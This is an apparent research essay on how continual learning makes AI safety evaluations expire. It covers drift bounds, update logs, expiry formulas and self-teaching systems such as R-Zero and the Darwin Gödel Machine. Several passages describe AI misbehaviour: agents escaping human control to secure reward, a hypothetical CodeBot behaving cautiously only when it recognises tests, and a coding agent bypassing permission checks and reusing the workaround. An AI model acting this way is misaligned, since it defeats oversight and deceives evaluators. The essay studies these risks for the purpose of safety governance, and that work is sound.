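Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it has to discover things that people don't already know. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset. If they are right, developers who want the most capable systems have a strong reason to stop freezing their models, and snapshot evaluations depend on frozen models.

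Hughes and colleagues' own examples show that ceilings are hard to avoid. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, but only in Go. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, started to run out of novelty after about a month of training because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. They therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with that month as its time horizon.

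AdA's plateau is evidence against the idea that autonomous learners improve forever. It is less reassuring for a company that tests every 90 days, because a system can learn a lot in the month before it levels off, as the system in the invented example did in 28 days.

### From novelty to danger

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, use this definition to argue that a safety certificate for an open-ended system can expire. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that an artifact *A* does and *M*<sub>t</sub> the observer's predictive model at time *t*. The estimated risk is then

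*R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*) = 𝔼[*h*(*A*) | *M*<sub>t</sub>]

An artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a limit ε. Certification fails if, for some times *t* < *t*′ < *t**,

*R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*<sub>t′</sub>) ≤ ε and *R*<sub>t</sub>(*A*<sub>t*</sub>) > ε

A system can meet the risk limit with one artifact and breach it with a later one. A research system might produce harmless discoveries for months and then find a way to make a dangerous pathogen.

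Only part of this follows from the definition of open-endedness. The novelty condition implies that an observer who stops watching will always face later artifacts that are harder to predict, so a test of an open-ended system becomes a worse guide to it over time. But neither condition concerns harm, and a program that invented new knitting patterns forever could satisfy both without hurting anyone.

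The argument from novelty to danger assumes that some of the new artifacts will be harmful. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about a parallel formula for alignment, which they say can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone because it also requires a notion of human values. The risk formula likewise requires a measure of harm, *h*, which novelty and learnability don't provide. The risk formula shows what an expired certificate would look like, but not how often certificates will expire.

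The formula also uses the observer's knowledge at time *t* for both estimates, so taken literally, it describes a breach that the observer could already predict. A greater danger for a developer is a later artifact whose risk looks low at time *t* but turns out to be high. Novelty makes such underestimates more plausible, but not certain.

Learnability supports the measured-change position. If watching a system for longer improves predictions, its developer has good reason to keep testing. But learnability doesn't guarantee safety, because it only requires that longer observation give better predictions than shorter observation. The system could become unfamiliar faster than the observer learns, and predictions would then get steadily worse even under constant observation.

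A rule triggered by the formal definition of open-endedness would stop applying just as a system became hardest to oversee. Hughes and colleagues point out that if people could no longer understand what a system produced, it would no longer be learnable for them and so would no longer count as open-ended.

Sheth and colleagues discuss several objections to their position. One is that open-ended methods can make AI safer, for example by generating varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. They accept this but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Another objection is that safety limits on open-ended systems may not work, or may remove what makes the systems useful. They answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development, and point to recent incidents with deployed agents as a reason to start now.

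Their proposal is more moderate than the paper's title. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery, and they ask policymakers to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended AI. So even some of the people most worried about open-ended learning would keep capability as part of the rule.

### Control through incentives

The designers of an open-ended system have only indirect control over what it produces. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares them to the regulators of an economy, who set incentives and conditions and then see what emerges. In Tierra, an early simulation of artificial life, the designer supplied one program that could copy itself. Evolution then produced parasites, and parasites that preyed on those parasites.

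Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer hopes to get, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue if they can learn for themselves. Evolution shows how much these can differ. If someone had used it to try to create a beneficial intelligence, it would still have rewarded survival and reproduction rather than intelligence or kindness. It eventually produced humans, who have their own desires and often use birth control to avoid reproducing.

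If small changes in the starting conditions can lead to very different results, a harmless early version is weak evidence that later ones will be harmless. This supports the learning-autonomy position, but Ecoffet and colleagues also give evidence against it. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads people released in Australia caused ecological havoc and failed to solve the problem they were meant to fix. The paper offers few confident recommendations because the evidence doesn't settle whether people can steer such processes reliably.

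In the fox experiment, breeders chose which foxes reproduced in each generation, so people were still judging the results and deciding which changes to keep. Nobody did this for the toads. The fox experiment therefore had little learning autonomy, and its contrast with the toads suggests that who decides which changes to keep may matter more than whether a system changes. However, animal breeding is weak evidence about software.

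Ecoffet and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which researchers run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy it, and let the copies continue separately with different random choices. If the copies developed similar abilities, an early test would predict later abilities better than the critics fear. If they diverged widely, researchers would learn little about the other copies by testing one.

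### Releasing a learner instead of an expert

At least one prominent developer has considered releasing a system that would do most of its learning on the job. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, described the idea on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knew little at first but was eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

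Sutskever thinks the usual goal, a system that can already do every job, is misleading because people can't do that either. They have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

A system that keeps learning after release is the clearest case for testing learning as well as current ability. A capability test on the day of release might show that the system knew little about hacking or biology, but it wouldn't measure how quickly the system could become an expert. Patel added that many copies could learn different jobs at once and combine what they had learned. One model might then become superintelligent in practice without improving its own learning algorithm.

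Sutskever was not proposing a trigger. In the same conversation, Patel made a good argument against keeping AI systems that learn away from the public. He pointed out that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no obvious reason why superhuman AI should be different. Sutskever said that he would release the system gradually under any plan, and that he had come to place more importance on deploying AI early and in steps.

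A rule that banned all learning after release would sacrifice valuable experience from use. But engineers decide when to change an aircraft or a version of Linux, and they can check a correction before it reaches every user. If copies of an AI system pooled their experience automatically, a harmful lesson could spread before anyone had checked it. Gradual release would offer the same protection only if the developer also controlled when the copies shared what they had learned.

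### Rules for a type of system

Cohen and colleagues would regulate some systems according to the kind of agent they are, without waiting for a test to reveal dangerous behaviour. They focus on agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans, especially those trained to maximise a reward. If people might withhold the reward, such an agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the chance.

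Cohen and colleagues don't think testing can solve this problem. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers may have to give an AI system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

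The rule proposed by Cohen and colleagues is a precedent for acting before a test shows danger, but it is triggered by long-term planning rather than learning. These are different properties, since a frozen system could be an excellent long-term planner and a system that learned every day might plan only one step ahead. Like Sheth and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues limit their rule to systems that are "sufficiently capable", so it would not cover the weak coding assistant.

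Michael Cohen's own research provides the best argument against banning all advanced planning agents. According to LawZero's profile of him, he found that such agents would probably interfere with their observations and compete with people for resources. The profile adds that this finding depends on several assumptions, and that he has had some success in designing agents that violate them. A ban could therefore block safe designs along with dangerous ones. A learning trigger has the same weakness if it ignores what a system learns, how far its learning can go and who checks the results.

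Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, proposes regulating agents by how they operate on their own rather than by how much computing power went into them. This kind of autonomy differs from learning autonomy, since a system can act alone without learning anything.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) comes closer to a learning trigger. It recommends that developers protect their critical software against theft, including by AI systems, "if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible". The proposal is mainly about AI that carries out AI research, but its wording would also apply to other learners. The condition depends on both how fast a system could improve and how dangerous it could become, so a program that quickly taught itself a board game would not meet it.

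The words "becomes possible" are hard to apply. A developer could say the condition has not been met because nobody has seen such a rise, and a critic could reply that it has been met because nobody has ruled one out. To settle this, they would need measurements of how the system changes as it learns.

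## The case for triggers based on measured change after deployment

Supporters of the measured-change position want developers to collect those measurements and act on them. The developer of the weak coding assistant would have to keep comparing it with the version the testers saw, and evaluate it again once it had changed too much, regardless of its score or how it had learned.

Under the other two positions, a developer may have to guess *r*, the rate at which a system could improve between assessments. A developer who keeps measuring the system can estimate *r* from the results. The estimate will be too low if learning suddenly speeds up, so some researchers also want monitors that forecast how a system will change.

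### Three ways for an evaluation to expire

In an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Fazl Barez imagines an assistant called CodeBot that does well in its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known flaws, and writes secure code by default. Barez describes three ways these results could go out of date over the next six months.

CodeBot's abilities could grow, as when it learns about hacking from the security researchers who use it.

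CodeBot's refusals could also weaken. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's defences. If the system updates itself to satisfy users, it learns that people who object usually have a legitimate purpose, and after thousands of conversations it refuses less often. A capability test could miss this change, because testers often use a version that doesn't refuse requests, and the assistant's skills may not have changed.

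Finally, CodeBot could learn to recognise tests by their formal wording and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. This would be a problem for the measured-change position, because if the developer measures change with tests, CodeBot could appear to stay the same, or even become safer, while its behaviour with users got worse.

Barez invented these scenarios and thinks continual learning at scale in the most advanced models is still some way off. But refusals could plausibly weaken. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan cites evidence in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that further training on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training.

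### Losing the last move

Developers now do safety training near the end of a model's training, then test the model and stop changing it. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 essay series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, calls this the last-mover advantage. Developers can correct what the model learned earlier, and nothing it experiences afterwards undoes the correction.

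A system that keeps learning is still being trained while it is in use, after its safety training. One essay in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, compares this with what people learn at work. Employees whose firm rewards billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an AI system may likewise take on whatever traits its job rewards.

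Filtering the training data becomes less useful too. Developers can remove dangerous material before training a model, but a system that keeps learning after deployment could learn it from users. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a whole dataset.

However, a developer can still be the last to change a model before people use it. The essay suggests doing a little character training, which shapes a model's values and manner, each day before the updated version goes back into use. Companies could also release snapshots of a learning system only as often as they can evaluate them thoroughly. Either way, users would get the system's updates in batches, and the developer could test each batch.

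### Bounded, readable updates and unbounded, opaque ones

How much a developer loses depends on the kind of update. Updates are bounded if they can move a system only a limited distance from the version testers saw, and unbounded if there is no such limit. They are readable if people can see what the system has learned, and opaque if they can't. Subramani and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree and consider the risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque.

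A coding assistant that keeps its lessons in a short text file is one of the safer kinds of learning system, because its developer can read the file, filter what goes into it, and delete it to restore the tested version. If the lessons go into the weights, the developer usually can't read them and has to rely on testing the system's behaviour, so a stricter rule for such systems would be reasonable.

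*angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later essay in the series, recommends plain-language memories that people can edit and updates they can reverse. A disadvantage of storing memories as text is that an agent could copy its files, and with them everything it had learned, without stealing any weights.

Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems with unbounded, opaque updates to the public, although competition from freely available models could change this. They think companies might plausibly use such systems mostly internally. In that case, a rule that covered only public products would miss the systems that most need regulating.

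### Drift bounds

A drift bound is a limit on how far a system may move from its tested state. If *B*<sub>0</sub> is its behaviour at the last evaluation and *B*<sub>t</sub> its behaviour now, the developer has to evaluate it again when

*d*(*B*<sub>t</sub>, *B*<sub>0</sub>) > δ

where *d* is a measure of distance and δ is the limit. To estimate *d*, the developer could put the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers.

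Nobody has settled how to measure an assistant's distance from its tested state, and simply counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose one assistant answers 300 of 1,000 prompts differently because it has learned a company's coding style. Another answers three differently, but those three answers now contain malware. The count would put the first assistant a hundred times further from its tested state, though its change is harmless.

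Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, deal with this by separating kinds of change. A large shift on capability benchmarks, a significant change in refusals or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. After a more general shift in behaviour, the developer would only have to update its documentation. It would also have to disclose changes to parts such as filters and tools. They don't try to settle where the thresholds should be. Their scheme is sensible, but it brings back much of the capability position, since the changes that require a full re-evaluation are changes in what the system can and will do.

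The limit also has to allow for normal variation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a monitor passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. The drift was easy to catch because the researchers had added it themselves, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit. With a different estimate of normal variation, the monitor also flagged three healthy agents.

Real measurements are messier, because a change in reviewers can hide a change in the system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 interviews that reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. The raw scores showed almost no trend, but a stricter reviewer had joined partway through, whose scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. After adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent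 had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. A developer who relied on the raw scores would have missed most of this improvement.

### Update logs

Barez also proposes that developers log what a system learns in use, so investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. For an assistant that keeps text notes, the log could be a history of edits. For one that changes its weights, it could list the conversations the assistant learned from, but researchers have no mature method for determining what it learned from them.

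Logs can also miss changes. Most of the movement in Zhang and Esposito's main index happened when the company had logged no new release. It may have come from unlogged settings, changes by the supplier of the underlying model, or a different mix of job candidates. They didn't study continual learning, which would add another source of change.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that two runs could leave the same complete log even though the system drifted from its intended goal in only one of them. A monitor that saw only the log would give both runs the same verdict and be wrong about one. If such pairs exist, perfect certification is impossible, but the paper accepts that developers can still get useful statistical guarantees about narrower kinds of drift.

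Outsiders have less information. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None let outsiders verify that the model in use was the one in the published evaluation, and six had terms that could restrict independent benchmarking. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so the obstacle is not mainly technical.

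### Separating stable parts from changeable ones

Barez also proposes building systems with a stable part that holds the safety behaviour and a changeable part that learns. The developer would check that the stable part was intact and still controlled what the system did. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar boundary for agents. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to propose new skills but not to modify security tests or expand its own access.

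This works for files and permissions, but doing it inside a neural network, where the same weights hold the safety training and the skills, is an open research problem. Chan asks whether existing methods could protect a module of unchanging core beliefs, but also points to evidence that a skill is hard to isolate from the broader abilities that support it.

Barez hopes that researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks will find another way to measure change. If they knew that 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, they could check them after every batch of updates and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed network. Gong and colleagues also cite findings that refusal features interact and partly duplicate one another, so losing a few might have a large effect or almost none.

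### Expiry dates

Barez wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, would give each piece of evidence a validity period. The developer would review the evidence when its period ended or something it depended on changed, whichever came first.

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a relevant change invalidates the earlier approval of some aviation software tools unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds, whereas AI governance documents in effect stay valid forever. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has to publish a new risk report every three to six months, though it doesn't have to show that an old result still holds for a model that has been learning.

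Reviewers could also ask for an expiry date for a safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. It recommends asking how long such an argument stays valid and what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Zhang and Esposito give a formula for the date. Let *q* be the variance that a week of unexplained change adds, *P* the variance just after a test, and *k* the size of change that the developer cares about. The result stops being informative after *s* weeks, where

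*s* = (*k*² − *P*) / *q*

For the interview agent, *k* was 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change around any release. Unexplained change had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so *q* was about 0.0074. With *P* at zero, this gives 5.4 weeks, close to Zhang and Esposito's estimate of about five. They call their estimate imprecise because the agent changed in a few sudden steps. An expiry date based on an average doesn't account for when a step will happen, so the result could be out of date a day after the test.

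### States, updates, trajectories and lineages

A drift bound compares a system with one earlier version of itself, which may not show where a problem came from or where it has spread. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets round a permission check to finish a repair. If it keeps no record of the workaround, the failure ends there. If it saves the workaround as a reusable skill, it may use it in later tasks, and a model trained on its work may inherit it. They therefore propose assessing four things:

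| What to assess | What the developer would find out about the coding agent |
|---|---|
| State | How often it bypasses permission checks now |
| Update | Whether saving a new skill makes this more frequent |
| Trajectory | Whether bypasses build up over many updates, or return after a repair |
| Lineage | Whether tools and models derived from it have the same fault |

To assess an update, the developer measures the risk *r*<sub>j</sub> of one kind of harm before and after it:

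Δ*r*<sub>j</sub> = *r*<sub>j</sub>(*S*<sub>t+1</sub>; *J*\*, *E*\*) − *r*<sub>j</sub>(*S*<sub>t</sub>; *J*\*, *E*\*)

*S*<sub>t</sub> and *S*<sub>t+1</sub> are the system before and after the update. The evaluator *J*\* and the test environment *E*\* stay the same, so a stricter evaluator can't make an unchanged system look worse, as the stricter reviewer nearly did with the interview agent.

The developer can also start two matched copies, let only one keep learning, and compare them later. This distinguishes changes caused by learning from other changes, which logs and drift scores can't do alone.

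Updates that are safe one at a time may be unsafe together, for example when a new skill combines with a new permission. Gong and colleagues list this important problem as unsolved. A developer who checks each update still has to test the whole system from time to time.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. The agency said the proof supported a move to continuous monitoring and updating. This is not official backing for triggers based on measured change, because the proof is about a different subject.

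In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that for any fixed, finite set of guardrails that block forbidden requests, some prompt will get through. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. It uses the statement that every program able to output a certain prompt is longer than *n* bits. If a checker could verify this statement for some prompt, a program could search for the verified case and output that prompt. For large *n*, the program would be far shorter than *n* bits, contradicting the verified statement.

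A checker can't verify some true statements about the length of programs. It doesn't follow that every filter must let some harmful prompt through, since a filter that rejected all prompts would stop every attack. Vassilev's practical conclusion about useful filters is still well supported, because attackers keep breaking these filters.

The argument also applies as much to frozen systems as to learning ones. Vassilev counts drift detection among the guardrails, so if the theorem shows a weakness in guardrails, drift monitors share it. NIST sensibly advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, but this advice doesn't come from the theorem.

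Triggers based on measured change can miss a new risk. Someone may find a new way around a frozen model's safeguards, and because the model hasn't changed, a drift bound would not require a new test. Developers therefore also need to retest when attackers' methods improve.

### Paying for the tests without teaching them

Critics object that nobody can afford to evaluate a system after every update. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually and warns that a system might adapt to repeated tests. Barez also worries that a system could learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe.

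A drift trigger doesn't require a full evaluation after every update, because the developer can use a quick check to decide when one is needed. Chan suggests probes that read a model's internal activity, and tests of whether it behaves consistently. For example, a self-driving car should respect traffic laws the same way day and night, even if the laws change. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

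Zhang and Esposito also show how cost should affect the time between tests, *T*. When sampling error is small,

*T* = √(2*c* / (κ*q*))

where *c* is the cost of a test, κ is the weight given to losses from acting on outdated information, and *q* is again the rate of unexplained change. If a system changes four times as fast, its developer should test it twice as often.

A developer can test a copy of the system and then delete it, so that the system doesn't learn from the tests. But if the developer rejects each update that fails and keeps trying until one passes, the process still selects for passing the tests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

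*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) offers a more rigorous answer for a narrow kind of system. It covers AI agents that make yes-or-no decisions from data, such as whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product. A validator freezes each proposed update and tests it on newly simulated cases in which "yes" would be wrong. The update goes into use only if its rate of false approvals is low enough.

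A fixed standard of proof would not be enough. If each faulty update had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Sun and colleagues therefore make the standard stricter each time. Apart from a small reserve, the error they allow at update number *n* is

δ<sub>n</sub> = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

These allowances add up to δ no matter how many updates there are. In the experiments δ was 0.5%, which limited the chance of ever deploying a faulty version under the simulated conditions.

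Across two tasks, false approval rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without the checks, but stayed at or below 4.5% with them. The best valid updates could have improved the agents' detection of true cases, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of that improvement.

Sun and colleagues had unlimited new cases with known answers, and could often test the agents' decision rules without running the language model. A company can't generate realistic cases of malicious use as easily, and a system that recognised simulations might behave better in them. Sun and colleagues' method also holds back every update until it passes testing. Under that rule, the coding assistant could no longer change each time a programmer accepted a suggestion, but its developer could collect a day's updates, test them on a frozen copy and release them together.

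## Whether self-directed learning can make a weak system dangerous

The disagreement over the weak coding assistant is partly about how far and how fast a system can improve by teaching itself. Researchers have tried self-teaching with board-game programs, language models that set their own problems, and agents that rewrite their own code. One board-game program went from random play to beating every human. Language models have gained much less, and their gains depend largely on how good they were to begin with and whether anything can reliably check their answers.

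### Learning Go from nothing

In 2017 Google's AI lab DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, a search method, an untrained neural network and a lot of computing power. For any board position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. At first these outputs were essentially random, so the program played terribly.

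Training repeated four steps:

1. Before each move, the program searched ahead from the current position, spending most of its effort on moves the network rated highly. The move it settled on was usually better than the network's first guess.
2. The program played both sides until the game ended, and the rules determined the winner.
3. The training software adjusted the network so that its guesses moved closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its predictions moved closer to the actual results.
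4. The improved network guided the search in the next games.

Searching ahead makes the program play slightly better than its network would alone, and the network then catches up by imitating the search. The next search starts from better guesses, so the program improves again. The program always plays against itself, which keeps the games from becoming too hard or too easy.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *SPADE* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, extended the approach to chess, shogi and Go, again with no human data. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, although DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

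A system can therefore begin with no skill and become superhuman within days. However, few dangerous skills are as easy to practise as Go or give such clear feedback. If breaking into computers were like Go in both respects, such rapid learning would almost settle the argument in favour of a learning trigger.

### Language models that set their own problems

A language model needs a substitute for the rules of Go. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. The model switches between two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to work out the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. The interpreter then checks the answer.

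The proposer earns a reward only if the problem is neither too easy nor impossible. If the solver succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

*r* = 1 − *p* when 0 < *p* < 1, and *r* = 0 when *p* is 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and zero for one that it always or never gets right. This keeps the difficulty matched to the solver's ability, as the evenly matched opponent does in Go.

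People supplied the interpreter, the problem types, a base model already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, and one example program that only returned its input. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without the example.

During training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its maths average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though it had practised only on programs. Its final overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best model of its size trained on human-written problems, which had used 57,000 of them.

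Weaker models gained less. A 3-billion-parameter coding model improved by 5.7 points, a 7-billion one by 10.2 and a 14-billion one by 13.2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which started at only 16.0%, gained 3.2 points. On tests that resembled the practice problems, the smallest coding model levelled off, while the two larger ones kept improving beyond 200 training steps. Self-teaching thus widened the gap between weak and strong models, which weakens the case for worrying about weak systems in particular.

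Zhao and colleagues also tried training only the solver and leaving the proposer as it was. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 45.4%, compared with 46.8% under the full method, a loss of about a fifth of the 7 points that the full method had added. Learning to choose better problems is one of the most autonomous parts of the process, but most of the improvement happened without it.

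### When a model marks its own work

Many subjects have no equivalent of a Python interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let a model check itself. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions. Another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

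*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The training software keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers agree, because unanimous answers suggest the question is too easy, and scattered ones suggest it is confusing or the majority answer is unreliable. The Solver then trains on the remaining questions.

Huang and colleagues ran this on three sizes of the same model and measured the average score on maths tests as training went on:

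| Model size | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion parameters | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first 15 steps, and every model later got worse. At its best, the largest model was about three points ahead of the same model trained with the Absolute Zero method on code instead of maths. A model can evidently mark its own work well enough to improve for a while.

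The marking became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, so by the third round more than a third of the answers the Solver was learning from were wrong. Scores later declined, but each model was still well above its starting score even at step 60, so "collapse", the word they use for the decline, is too strong.

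In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept a self-taught model improving for longer by adding a Judge that learns alongside the two other roles, the Challenger and the Solver. A Judge that learned from its own scores would reinforce its own mistakes, so they trained it on pairs of answers where they had a separate reason to expect one to be better. For example, the Solver's answer should usually beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering questions. An answer assembled from several solved sub-problems should usually beat one the Solver gave in a single attempt.

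With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The model was still improving when Chu and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked after two rounds in their runs. When they froze the Judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds.

The Judge's lessons were sometimes wrong. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the same pairs of answers, and in the first round it picked the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time. The other kind of pair was much more reliable at that stage, at 87.9%. Pairs with assembled answers became more reliable than the other kind only after the Solver had improved enough to handle the sub-problems.

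J-Zero is good evidence that self-teaching without an outside checker doesn't always fail within a few rounds. It doesn't show that a model can do without human judgement, because the Judge began as a model that other researchers had already trained to recognise good answers. Chu and colleagues also tested only Challengers and Solvers with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

All these models are far behind the best ones. The 4-billion-parameter model in J-Zero improved from 8.96% to 16.15% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. By the end of 2025, the strongest commercial models could solve nearly all AIME problems.

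### Starting without human text

Every language model described so far learned from human writing before it began teaching itself. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) came closer to AlphaZero by starting with random weights and no human text.

Cowsik and colleagues train two small networks together. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict each byte of the output. The generator is rewarded for programs that build on what the learner has recently learned. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for output that was hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes, from which the learner learns nothing, like the television showing static in the discussion of open-endedness.

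By round 512, the generator had found a program that produces the Fibonacci sequence. Choosing programs at random would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. As Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power, the learner steadily improved at predicting English text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. It also learned to reverse a string of characters with almost perfect accuracy after seeing enough examples in its input.

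The result is striking for a system that began with nothing, but the system is not a capable language model. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the larger model in Fan and colleagues' experiment. People designed the reward after trying several, and they used real text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings.

The method also has a limit that more practice or computing power can't remove. A model that studies programs can discover general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, but not facts about the world, such as which software a hospital runs or how a particular virus spreads.

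Other self-play systems get around this limit by giving the model access to outside information. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, which writes its questions and reference answers from documents, and Agent0, which practises with tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without human-written questions and answers, and reports that they match or beat agents trained with such data. The weak coding assistant has a richer source of information than these systems, because its users show it their code all day.

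### From skill libraries to self-rewriting agents

Other researchers have tried to build agents that keep finding new things to learn. In DeepMind's XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, software generated a huge variety of games for agents to practise. AdA, the agent that ran out of novelty after about a month, learned in a later version of XLand. In 2023 the agent Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. It chose its own goals and added programs that worked to a library of skills, while GPT-4's weights stayed the same.

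Voyager could add skills but couldn't change how it learned them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes this point about several such systems and contrasts them with agents that rewrite the process they use to improve. The idea of such agents goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. In practice, almost nobody can prove that about a change to a complicated AI system.

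Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a program that let it run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite that program but not the model's weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The software picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have produced few successors, but every agent has some chance.
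2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test.
4. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent had improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real problems in Python software. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. People had supplied the model, the first agent, the tests and the rules for choosing parent agents.

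The archive was important. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad change made further progress harder. When they let only the original agent make the changes, progress soon tapered off. Twice in the history of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored worse than its parent but later led to something better, so testers can't rule out a much better version just because the latest one got worse.

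### A weak score or a weak set-up?

Most of the successful changes were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view and edit part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best one. The process added no programming knowledge to its language model.

Zhang and colleagues then put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the first agent and the best one. The first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%. Anyone who tested the model only in the first agent would therefore have seen less than a third of the score it reached in the best one.

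Supporters of capability triggers can cite this result, because a system that seems to become dangerous by rewriting its own tools may have been capable all along, and a better test could have detected that. But the tester would have to think of the same improvements before the agent did. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed two weeks of computing to find them, and few pre-release evaluations include a comparable search.

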